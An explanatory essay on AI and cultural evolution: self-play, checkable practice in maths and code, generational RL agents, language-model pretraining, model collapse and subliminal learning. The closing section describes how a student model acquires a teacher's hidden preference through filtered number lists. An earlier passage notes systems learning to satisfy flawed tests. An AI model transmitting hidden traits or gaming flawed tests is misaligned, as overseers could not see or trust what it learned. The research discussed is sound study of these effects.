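After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads as 151 ÷ 227, or about two thirds. The rule adjusts to any fixed bias, so it is more general than the first rule. But if the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails in that order, Laplace's rule only settles on one third for heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every throw. "General" can therefore be a useful description of a mind that can't solve every conceivable problem. Chollet's octopus example shows that people have limits, which nobody disputes.

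Yudkowsky's next example is AlphaGo Zero. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one could have reinvented the game alone and then beaten the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days without learning from their games. Chollet's argument that no individual can outdo a civilisation therefore fails for Go, and Yudkowsky asks what makes designing AI different. He also rejects drawing conclusions from people with high IQs, because all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, and the small differences among them are little evidence of what a very different mind could do.

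Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum with guidance from four chess masters. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky infers that combining human brains is inefficient, because people can exchange thoughts only through slow speech and writing. Each newborn also has to learn human knowledge from the beginning, whereas a machine could copy it.

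The chess game is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero. It was only one game, and the crowd chose its moves by vote, so a good idea was useless until most voters accepted it. In science, a laboratory can pursue an idea that the others reject. Kasparov had also learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents. His win shows that a well-trained individual can beat a badly organised group, but he may still have owed most of his skill to other people.

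The points about speech and newborns are better, because they identify specific human limits that computers need not share. Yudkowsky accepts that removing those limits would leave other bottlenecks. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, he would expect progress to be perhaps 50 times faster, since their experiments would still need computer time. The figure is a guess, but he expects a large gain, whereas Chollet thinks such bottlenecks cancel nearly all of it.

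Yudkowsky's boldest step is to generalise from Go. Human civilisation, he writes, "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play; we didn't learn from aliens". He sees no strong reason why a future "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass human understanding of how to reason or do science, as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human understanding of Go. But civilisation also learned from the physical world, including from boats that leaked and crops that failed, and people often had to wait a season for the result.

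### What Go provides and the world doesn't

*Limits to Learning*, an essay from an online forum about AI, builds on this difference. What a network learns depends on its size and its data, which the essay compares to thinking and observing. In Go, self-play supplied virtually unlimited data, so in practice only the network's size limited what it could learn. Elsewhere, data comes from trying things and failing, and a larger network can't make up for observations that nobody has made. Physicists could test new theories in a back yard a few centuries ago, but a new observation today may require a machine that costs billions.

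The essay concludes that one AI can't get far ahead of the culture around it, though a large group of AI systems might develop a culture of its own and become dangerous that way. It goes too far in claiming that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence, since the chimpanzees studied by Herrmann and colleagues rarely managed to copy people. A commenter also objects that intelligence includes how fast someone learns. The author accepts that a better learner gets more from the same data but expects the advantage to diminish quickly. The rate probably varies between fields, and Go can't settle the question because a Go program never runs short of data.

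Go differs from other fields in more than the quantity of data available. The program can work out exactly what position follows any move and can determine the winner from the rules without error. Losing a game does almost no harm. Self-play also provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, which is one way competition can generate new tasks. Other fields may have only some of these advantages.

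| Field | What checks an attempt | Usual wait | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules | Seconds | Nothing that affects who won |
| Formal mathematics | A program that verifies every step of a proof | Seconds to hours | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Programming | Automated tests | Seconds to hours | Whatever the tests leave out |
| Medicine | Experiments and clinical trials | Months to years | Rare or delayed effects |

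### Mathematics, programming and experiments

If the key is practice that can be checked, the method should work beyond games wherever a computer can mark the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested this on mathematics. The company gave a language model already trained on human writing problems with known answers, and rewarded it for correct results without showing it worked solutions. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model, called R1-Zero, practised in a similar way to AlphaGo Zero but, unlike it, started from what people had written.

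Progress since then has been very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. These problems have definite answers, whereas research mathematicians must also decide what is worth proving. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with proofs a computer can verify, and that OpenAI warned the others might contain errors. Exact checks are valuable here because nobody can read hundreds of difficult papers quickly.

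Success is harder to measure in programming than in Go. The whole aim in Go is to win by the rules, whereas programs are often judged by tests that people write, and those tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, marks a solution correct if it passes the supplied tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that AI systems often failed, in early 2026, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that practises against such tests learns partly to satisfy their mistakes.

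Laboratory science lacks the speed and exactness of Go. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI system, Claude, had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Whoever deserves the credit, years of laboratory work came first. Yudkowsky's reply named protein folding as a problem an advanced AI might solve, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved one part of it, predicting a protein's shape. AlphaFold learned from a public collection of structures that experimenters had assembled over about half a century. An AI can extract far more from such a record than people had, but only after someone has created it.

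Researchers disagree about what remains to be achieved. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (May 2026) that current models are strong at code and mathematics but still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Later mathematical results make his claim about breakthroughs less certain. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is sceptical of runaway self-improvement and interprets the results of OpenAI's systems on real research tasks as flat.

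*Limits to Learning* correctly explains why Go was easy, but it is wrong if it means that Go was a special case. Mathematics and much of programming share enough of Go's advantages for AI systems to get very far through practice. In fields where results come from cell cultures or patients, a faster thinker can choose better experiments and waste fewer, but it must still wait for the results. Running many experiments in parallel would help, but this requires laboratories, money and cooperation, which is why a civilisation matters most in these fields.

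### Human players after AlphaGo

People kept learning Go after programs surpassed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare each player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's preferred move. This required simulating 58 billion positions, about 10,000 per move.

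Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had made in the same situation before, and these were more strongly associated with good play than new moves had been in the past. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to break with tradition and explore.

Copying could explain part of this. A move that is new in the record of human games may be one that the player saw a program make. The study is also observational, so it can't completely separate the effect of the programs from other changes in how professionals train. Still, the timing is hard to explain without the programs, and copying from them would itself be cultural transmission.

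Brinkmann and colleagues describe the wider phenomenon in *Machine Culture* (2023), the paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. They define machine culture as culture that machines generate or help to pass on. Machines can affect each part of cultural evolution. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero produce new variants, chatbots transmit information, and recommendation systems influence which songs or news stories people notice and keep.

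Human Go players can't copy the program's weights. They study its moves and its estimates of who is winning, and have to work out the reasons for themselves, so the transmission loss is large. Professionals still learn enough to improve their play, and one who learns a new opening from AlphaGo Zero may teach it to a student. The program doesn't learn from either of them and can go on improving without them.

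## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn from earlier generations

AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of about its own strength because it played against itself. Several research groups, most prominently at DeepMind, have asked whether a population of agents could keep giving one another new problems in the same way, and whether later agents could build on what earlier ones learned. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by making actions that led to higher scores, or rewards, more likely.

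### Why a lone agent runs out of things to learn

*Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes a simple model of learning from rewards, in which the learner changes its estimate of an action's value a little after each attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

If pressing a lever always brings a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the agent's estimate of the reward rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, so the agent learns less from each press than from the last. An agent that picks the actions it rates highest soon repeats the same few, and in an unchanging world those actions keep producing the same results.

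*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a one-player version of Go to show how a lone learner can run out of things to learn. The player puts black stones on an empty board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it can't improve further. Adding a second player, whose white stones get in the way, gives the first player far more to learn.

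Researchers can keep a lone agent learning by building new worlds for it, but this takes a lot of work. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem" and propose that other learners can solve it. When one player finds a better strategy, its opponent's old strategy stops working. The opponent has to adapt, which creates a new problem for the first player. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated series of challenges an autocurriculum. The agents in it explore even if each only does what seems best, because what is best keeps changing.

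An autocurriculum can also cycle, so that players keep adapting without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock will switch to paper, the opponent will switch to scissors, and the first player will then switch to rock. Programs that learn by self-play can cycle in the same way if they forget how to beat their older versions, so developers usually make them practise against a varied set of past opponents. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a long cultural memory did something similar for humans, and that other apes lacked it. This is a reasonable guess, but their paper is a manifesto and doesn't test it.

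### The hope of compounding innovation

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues turned these ideas into a broader programme. They aim for "compounding innovation", in which each innovation creates new experiences from which agents can learn the next one. They think three kinds of social structure helped produce it in nature.

- **Living side by side.** Competition for food pushes some animals to look for sources that others have neglected. It can also start an arms race, as when faster cheetahs favour faster prey, which in turn favour still faster cheetahs.
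- **Social relationships.** Animals that recognise one another can cooperate, deceive and learn from successful members of their group.
- **Larger organised units.** Cells formed animals and insects formed colonies. The larger unit divides up the work and influences what its members experience. Biologists call such changes major evolutionary transitions.

AI researchers have had some success with the first two structures. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, trained against several pools of opponents that forced it to cope with different strategies, and it eventually rivalled champion players of the video game StarCraft II. But Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see a limit to each structure. In two-player contests, skilled players end up with a few strategies, each of which beats some of the others and loses to the rest. Social learners can copy only what somebody already does. Members of larger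 units tend to become simpler, as in insect colonies whose specialised castes have smaller brains, and simpler members produce less that is new. Human culture may be an exception, since people belong to several overlapping groups and keep their general abilities.

They also state that "contemporary multi-agent algorithms still fail at compounding innovation". They hope that a system with all three structures will succeed where each alone has fallen short, but they do not present one.

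They justify the attempt by arguing that an AI trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which produced evidence that light behaves as a wave, could not have predicted the result because nothing in its data contained the answer. This is too strong, since Thomas Young had already reasoned that light might behave like waves in water, though he still needed the experiment to find out. New data also need not come from other agents, because a single agent in a laboratory can observe things that nobody has seen before. The argument is much better for small simulated worlds, where a capable learner soon runs out of new things to observe, than for the physical world.

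### An agent that learned to imitate

Agents can't build on one another's discoveries until they can learn from one another. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained an agent to do this in a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres. The agent gained a point for entering each sphere in the right order and lost one for a mistake. The order and the positions changed in every episode, so it couldn't memorise a route in advance. With *n* spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order was

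2 ÷ [1 × 2 × 3 × … × (*n* − 1)],

or one in 3 with four spheres, one in 12 with five and one in 60 with six.

A programmed expert, which knew the order, was present part of the time. To make the agent learn from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues added five components to ordinary reinforcement learning.

1. The agent had a memory that lasted throughout an episode.
2. It had an expert to watch.
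3. The expert vanished and reappeared at random, so the agent did better if it remembered what it had seen.
4. Training also made the network predict where the expert was, so that it would notice the expert at all.
5. The landscapes became larger and rougher as the agent improved.

The agent scored zero if it lacked a memory, an expert or training to notice the expert. An agent that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres altogether, because most guesses lost it points. The gradual increase in difficulty mattered mainly in complex landscapes.

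Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from the expert, and how much of that it retained, with a single score:

transmission = ½ × (full − solo) ÷ *E* + ½ × (half − solo) ÷ *E*.

Here *E* is the expert's points, and the other terms are the agent's points when the expert stays for the whole episode (full), leaves halfway through (half) or never appears (solo). Suppose the expert earns 20 points and the agent earns none alone. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but remembers nothing earns 20 if the expert stays and 10 if it leaves halfway, so its transmission score is 0.75. An agent that also remembers perfectly earns 20 in both cases and scores 1. An agent that ignores the expert scores 0.

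In a simple landscape, the score rose to 0.75 during training as the agent learned to follow, and then approached 1 as it learned to remember. The score then fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert. The agent became slightly more efficient than the expert, which always went through the middle of each sphere, because it found that touching the edge was enough. The agent that trained alone never learned to experiment. Learning from others therefore came first and made individual learning possible. This matches the cultural intelligence hypothesis about children, though the agent's skill was far narrower.

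To test longer retention, Bhoopchand and colleagues let the agent watch an expert for 900 steps and then left it alone for another 8,100. It kept scoring well for several times the length of the demonstration, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. It could also learn from recordings of a person, but the only person recorded was a member of the research team.

The agent copied experts faithfully, even when they were wrong. A correct order could be followed in either direction, and across 1,000 trials the agent always completed the circuit in the direction it had seen. But it also copied an expert that followed a wrong order, and kept following that order after the expert had gone. The agent had trained only with near-perfect experts, so training had given it no reason to ignore one.

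Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the agent's ability to imitate to Cecilia Heyes's "cognitive gadgets", because the agent learned it from rewards alone. The comparison is fair, with the qualification that the designers supplied the habit of attending to others, much as a genetic "starter kit" does for children in Heyes's account. The experiment also includes only one act of transmission, from an expert whose knowledge came from programmers.

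### Adding more generations

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) let each generation of agents learn from the one before. To pass their test, the last of *G* generations, each with *T* steps of experience, has to outperform a single agent that has had *G* × *T* steps.

New agents only see what their predecessors do, and have to discover how much of it is worth imitating. They don't receive their predecessors' weights or memories, though a computer could copy both exactly. In the first version of the method, all agents have the same fixed weights, and what they learn accumulates in their memories.

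1. Training first teaches a network to learn from others. It practises alongside an "oracle", a program that knows the answer but makes deliberate mistakes.
2. Each practice episode consists of several trials at the same task. The chance that the agent can see the oracle at any moment falls evenly from the first trial to the last. With four trials, it is 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%.
3. The researchers then remove the oracle and set a new task. The first generation has nobody knowledgeable to watch.
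4. The second generation starts with empty memories and watches the best member of the first repeat its final performance. The chance of seeing it again falls to zero, so the newcomers must finish alone.
5. The best newcomer becomes the model for the third generation, and so on.

In the second version, a generation lasts for an entire training run and learning accumulates in the weights. Each new network starts from random weights and can see the previous generation act, with a probability that falls from 100% to zero over the run.

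Cook and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, agents had to discover a hidden sequence of up to 24 digits. In this task they could watch the whole previous generation, not only its best member. In the second, they had to find goals in the right order on a 7-by-7 grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, they had to plan a short route between cities without full information about their locations. The memory version of this task had six cities, and the training version had 24.

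Both versions of the method beat the single agents on all three tasks. In the training version of the digit task, agents that had learned from one earlier generation beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. With 24 cities this took two generations, and later generations added less. The result for six cities is weaker evidence, because the single agent with longer training episodes failed to learn and the published comparison uses a single agent with shorter episodes.

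Part of the benefit of replacing a trained network with a new one comes from the fresh start, which a single system can have without any culture. Networks that train for a long time tend to get stuck in whatever they learned first. A new network doesn't have this problem, and it can still learn from what the old one discovered. Cook and colleagues tested the effect of a fresh start by resetting only the last two layers of a single agent's network. This also helped, and combining resets with learning from predecessors helped more.

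The comparison also slightly favors the generational agents. *G* × *T* counts the experience along one line of descent, but each generation had between three and eight agents, and later agents could learn from the best of them. A stricter test would give the lone learner as many attempts as the whole population, for example by running several long-lived agents and keeping the best. This might narrow the gap, though probably not by much where the single agents had already stopped improving.

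In the digit task, agents that had practised with a very accurate oracle accumulated less because they relied on it and explored too little, while those that had practised with a very inaccurate one didn't learn to watch others. Even with a well-chosen oracle, agents on the grid usually did slightly worse in their last trial or two, when they were mostly or entirely on their own.

### Accumulation with almost no thought

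The routes between cities got shorter over the generations, as the homing pigeons' routes did. This kind of improvement requires very little intelligence. In *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, Dalmaijer (2022) simulated the pigeon experiment with agents that don't evaluate their routes or deliberately communicate. At each step, an agent's direction is a weighted mixture of four somewhat random headings: towards the goal, towards its companion, towards the next landmark on the route it remembers, and straight on.

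As with the pigeons, a newcomer regularly replaced the more experienced member of each pair. The newcomers benefited from following an established route and, more surprisingly, their companions benefited too. A newcomer has no old detours to remember, so it strays towards the goal more often than away from it. Because the two try to stay together, the newcomer pulls its companion towards the goal, then remembers the slightly straighter route that results.

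Dalmaijer measured efficiency as the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled. Efficiency rose by an average of 0.092 per generation with the settings that produced the most improvement. Removing the agents' memory reduced this gain to 0.010, and removing their attraction to each other eliminated it. Agents without any sense of where the goal was still gained 0.088 per generation. This fits poorly with the explanation that routes improve because newcomers stray towards the goal, since these newcomers had no reason to do so. Dalmaijer notes that their routes were so poor at first that they had plenty of room for improvement.

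Regularly replacing agents made much less difference when the agents navigated well. With the best settings for each arrangement, final efficiency was 0.945 with regular replacement, 0.941 for fixed pairs and 0.931 for agents travelling alone. Efficiency cannot exceed 1, the score for a straight line, so this is what Derex calls Type I improvement, which stays within a given set of possibilities. The later journal version, *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (Dalmaijer, 2024), drops the word "culture" from the title.

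The pigeons themselves may use an equally simple strategy. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* compared seven strategies they might use. All seven shortened the routes, and the simplest, averaging the two birds' routes, fitted the data best overall.

Cook and colleagues' agents had to learn much more than these navigators did, including when to trust a demonstrator, but their tasks also had fixed best answers. Steady improvement over generations is therefore poor evidence of general intelligence unless later generations can also do new kinds of things.

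### Richer worlds, 2025–2026

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested social learning in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft. Four agents gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters, earning rewards for 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Agents that trained alongside an expert got −0.056 on Bhoopchand's transmission score, and −0.010 when an extra training target encouraged them to notice others. Neither score differs meaningfully from zero.

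This result is only weak evidence against social learning, because the expert was barely better than an agent that couldn't see it, averaging 15.84 achievements to the agent's 15.44. Even if watching the expert had made the agent equally good, the transmission score would have been only about 0.025, well within the margin of error of 0.08. The agents might have learned from a much better expert. The agents also tended to drift apart, and when Ye and colleagues rewarded them for staying close, they followed one another and achieved less.

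The agents did benefit from what others had left behind, without learning how to make it. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time, compared with 75% if agents had chosen among the four agents' tables at random. Agents placed with others were also more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as building a furnace.

In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), simulated foragers take up farming without instruction. Agents that value future rewards learn to water plants and spread seeds, and social learning then stabilises the practice. Farming is closer to a new way of life than a shorter route is. But the researchers had built a world in which watering and sowing were possible and beneficial, and social learning consisted of cloning agents. Agents did not teach each other, and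 none could combine ideas from two others.

In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent plays a video game for two lives and then writes a message of advice to its successor. Over ten generations, performance improved in all eight games that the first generation hadn't already mastered, though with occasional setbacks in two of them. One cause of these setbacks was messages that described only one of two good strategies, which discouraged successors from trying the other. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups of students had a similar problem.

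Other recent projects use populations of language models. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) stores a population's best answers and uses them to update each agent's weights, and in *TerraLingua* (2026) agents build on one another's artifacts. These agents have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their progress can't show what a population of machines would develop from scratch.

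*Time Without Death* (2026) reviews this field and accepts that accumulation can emerge among artificial agents. Compounding innovation is a much higher standard, and none of these populations has met it. Each remains in a small world whose designers decided which actions were possible and what counted as success. The small scale of the experiments may be part of the reason. Each of Cook and colleagues' experiments took half an hour or less on one to four graphics processors, which is very little computing compared with what leading AI systems use.

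Those leading systems became broadly capable by learning from human writing and then practising on problems with checkable answers, without generations of agents watching one another. This counts against the idea that machines need a society of their own to acquire broad abilities, but it doesn't answer Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' worry that systems trained this way will eventually run out of new things to learn. To support their solution, researchers would have to show that a population keeps inventing things its designers hadn't anticipated, long after a single learner with the same total computing power has stopped.

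## Language models trained on what people have written

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict text written by millions of people. This is a form of social learning. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes language models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". But the models copy text, which records only part of what its authors could do.

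### Copying everyone in proportion

During pretraining, the network gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The penalty for each guess is

penalty = −ln *P*,

where *P* is the probability it gave to the token that the author actually wrote. The penalty is 0.69 if *P* was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. Training adjusts the weights to make the average penalty as small as possible.

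This rule favours accurate copying over truth. Suppose nine writers in ten name Canberra as the capital of Australia and the tenth names Sydney. A network that gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10% has an average penalty of 0.33. A network that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth, but its average penalty is 0.47 because it receives a penalty of 4.6 each time a writer names Sydney. A network therefore minimises its penalty by repeating people's mistakes as often as people make them. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, everyone copies the most skilled person, whereas pretraining copies all writers in proportion to how much of their text is in the training data.

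Training on text that contains mistakes is less of a handicap than it sounds, because a network can learn from context where mistakes are likely. The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more likely to appear in a careless forum post than in an encyclopaedia, and a network has to learn that difference to predict well. It therefore learns a good deal about which kinds of writing are reliable, and developers can later train it to answer in the style of the reliable kind. They also select the text before training begins.

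A language model still loses much of the text it is trained on. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, it has room for about 0.07 bits per token, far too little to store the text word for word. It can keep only what helps with prediction in many places, such as grammar, common facts and frequent patterns of argument.

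### How children learn, and what reward adds

Children learn mostly from a few people they know. They can choose whom to watch, and an adult who sees what a child is looking at can name the object. A network in pretraining cannot choose whose writing it learns from, and nobody adjusts the material to what it has failed to learn. It also cannot ask questions or try things out.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, point out that children also copy selectively. Children tend to imitate what a person meant to do and leave out failed attempts and obvious mistakes, though they sometimes copy pointless steps. Yiu and colleagues think that language models imitate differently, by mapping one pattern onto another. They add that the models' excellent grammar shows that patterns in text are enough to learn complex syntax, so children may learn some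 of their grammar from patterns too.

Later stages of training give the network feedback on its own output. Some comes from people who rate its answers, which Yiu and colleagues regard as another form of cultural transmission. The rest comes from checks such as comparing its answer to a mathematical problem with the known one. This is closer to individual learning, because the network learns from the results of its own attempts, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did.

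Learning from text and learning from reward can build on each other. Evans and colleagues report that when training rewards a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning becomes more like a conversation, in which it questions and checks ideas from different points of view. Strengthening this habit made the models more accurate. Nobody had trained them to reason this way, but the text they learned from contains many arguments between people. It is plausible that the models picked up the habit in pretraining and that reward then selected for it.

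### A library, a market or a mind

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, March 2025) objects to treating such models as individual minds. The paper classes them with writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others know, and with markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise that knowledge. A market price condenses the plans and costs of many producers and buyers into one number, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest without knowing that it happened. The price is useful even though it leaves out most of the detail. Farrell and colleagues think a language model does something similar for text. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, along with the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

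They contrast this with how people and animals act on the world, build and revise models of it, and set new goals. Without individuals who can do these things, a cultural technology would have nothing to transmit. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same, but in 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from it and denied that more data and computing power would close the gap. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi maintain this position and call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

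The comparison explains much about how models behave. A system that reproduces the typical patterns of text should be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones, and it may make a culture more uniform. The comparison also explains why AI companies depend so heavily on text written by strangers.

The argument is weaker on what a model can do. Farrell and colleagues say that these systems have no conception of truth and falsity and "simply sample and generate text and images". That is a fair description of pretraining, as the Canberra example shows, but a poor one of a system that has since practised on millions of problems and been rewarded only for correct answers. Such training does separate true from false, at least where a computer can check. Farrell and colleagues reply that even the newest reasoning models usually start from a dialogue with a human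 user, but most scientists also work on questions that somebody else raised.

### Tests of imitation and innovation

Yiu and colleagues tried to measure the difference between passing on what is known and finding something new. They described problems in which the usual tool was missing and offered three other objects. For drawing a circle without a compass, the objects were a ruler, which belongs with a compass but doesn't help; a teapot, which has a round base to trace; and a stove, which is no use. In the imitation task, participants said which object went best with the usual tool. In the innovation task, they chose an object to solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of expected answers from 30 adults, 42 children aged three to seven, and five language models.

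| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Text-davinci-003 scored 8.9%, below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing, so its errors were systematic. It typically erred by choosing the associated object, the ruler, as one would expect from a system that had learned which words occur together and little about what the objects can do.

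GPT-4 is harder to fit into this account. OpenAI released it only a few months after text-davinci-003, and it scored 67 points higher on innovation. It did clearly worse than the adults, but the nine-point gap between it and the children could be due to chance, given the sample sizes. Yiu and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from training on images or from human ratings. Choosing the teapot from a list of three objects is also much easier than thinking of it without a list.

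A second line of experiments used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when a certain block or combination of blocks is placed on it. Four-year-olds who played freely with the machine figured out how it worked. Yiu and colleagues then gave several language models a written account of what the children had done and seen, and the models failed to infer the right principle. Two reinforcement learning programs also did badly, even though they had been trained on every possible principle beforehand. Some of the language models cited the researchers' earlier papers on blickets in their answers, which shows how hard it is to keep a published test new to a model trained on text from the internet.

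These results are for systems from 2022 and 2023. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that newer systems are much better at discovering unfamiliar rules, so the blicket results are not good evidence of their limits.

### Results that nobody had written down

A proof of a previously unproved theorem can't be a summary of existing text. By late 2026, AI companies were claiming such results, and some of these claims deserve more trust than others.

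The near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems is good evidence of skill but not of new knowledge, since the answers were already known. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts are better evidence of new knowledge, at least where a computer can verify the proofs. Anyone can run the checking program without having to trust OpenAI or its model, although a mathematician should still confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The other manuscripts remain unconfirmed until mathematicians check them. Anthropic's enzyme system is the least clear case because of the Copenhagen group's earlier work.

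A verified new theorem doesn't refute Farrell and colleagues outright, because they expect large models to reveal connections across human knowledge that no single person could see. Some discoveries also seem to be very close to what people have already written. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, researchers who map the ideas in a scientific field from its publications can predict which papers will have "twins", nearly simultaneous discoveries by people working independently. If the existing literature makes a discovery likely, a system trained on that literature is well placed to make it.

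But the human twins learned from the same literature, and people still say that each of them made the discovery, so dependence on a culture doesn't distinguish the model from the mathematician. The new proofs undermine the narrower claim that a system trained on text can only return what people put into it. They provide much less evidence about Yiu and colleagues' other claim, that innovation requires contact with a changing external world, because a mathematician can make a lot of progress without such contact.

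### When models learn from other models

Text written by language models now enters the record that later models learn from, which is why Guilbeault and colleagues call AI both a mirror and an engine of culture. Developers also deliberately train models on other models' output. In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), this passes on much of the teacher's performance to a model that is cheaper to run. Some of what the teacher learned is lost in distillation, unlike when a file of weights is copied.

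Models trained on the output of earlier models can get steadily worse over generations. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this danger, known as model collapse. Rare items tend to disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 words. The chance that the word doesn't appear is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't, a successor that learned only by counting those 1,000 words would never use it. Real training sets are vastly larger and networks don't simply count, but the same thing happens to facts and expressions that are rare enough. Some archaeologists have proposed the same process, called cultural drift, to explain the loss of skills in small populations.

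The remedy turns out to be simple. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse no longer occurred when they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing the data with it. A small calculation shows why. Let each generation estimate some average from its training data and then produce an equally large batch of new data, with a random error whose typical squared size is *s*. If every batch replaces the last, the errors pile up in full, and after *n* generations the expected squared error is

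*n* × *s*.

If the batches accumulate, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so its error counts for only 1/*n*² as much. The expected squared error is then

*s* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64*s*. After 100 generations, the error is 100*s* in the first case and 1.63*s* in the second.

The web works more like the second case, since new text mostly adds to old text rather than replacing it. People also tend to publish the machine output they like and discard the rest, a selection effect that Gerstgrasser and colleagues left for later work. The result depends on somebody keeping the original human text, but developers can store a copy of what people wrote before language models existed, which preserves existing knowledge without adding to it.

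### Traits that selection can't see

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up traits from its teacher that don't appear in the training text. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love, say, wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
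2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each.

In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 97.9%.

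Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so whatever gave the teacher its preference for wolves also slightly changed the numbers it produced. When a student with the same starting weights learns to produce those numbers, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did, and it acquires the preference too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identifies a single direction in the network's internal activity that accounts for most of this transfer. Adding that direction to an untrained model reproduces the trait, and removing it from the student suppresses it.

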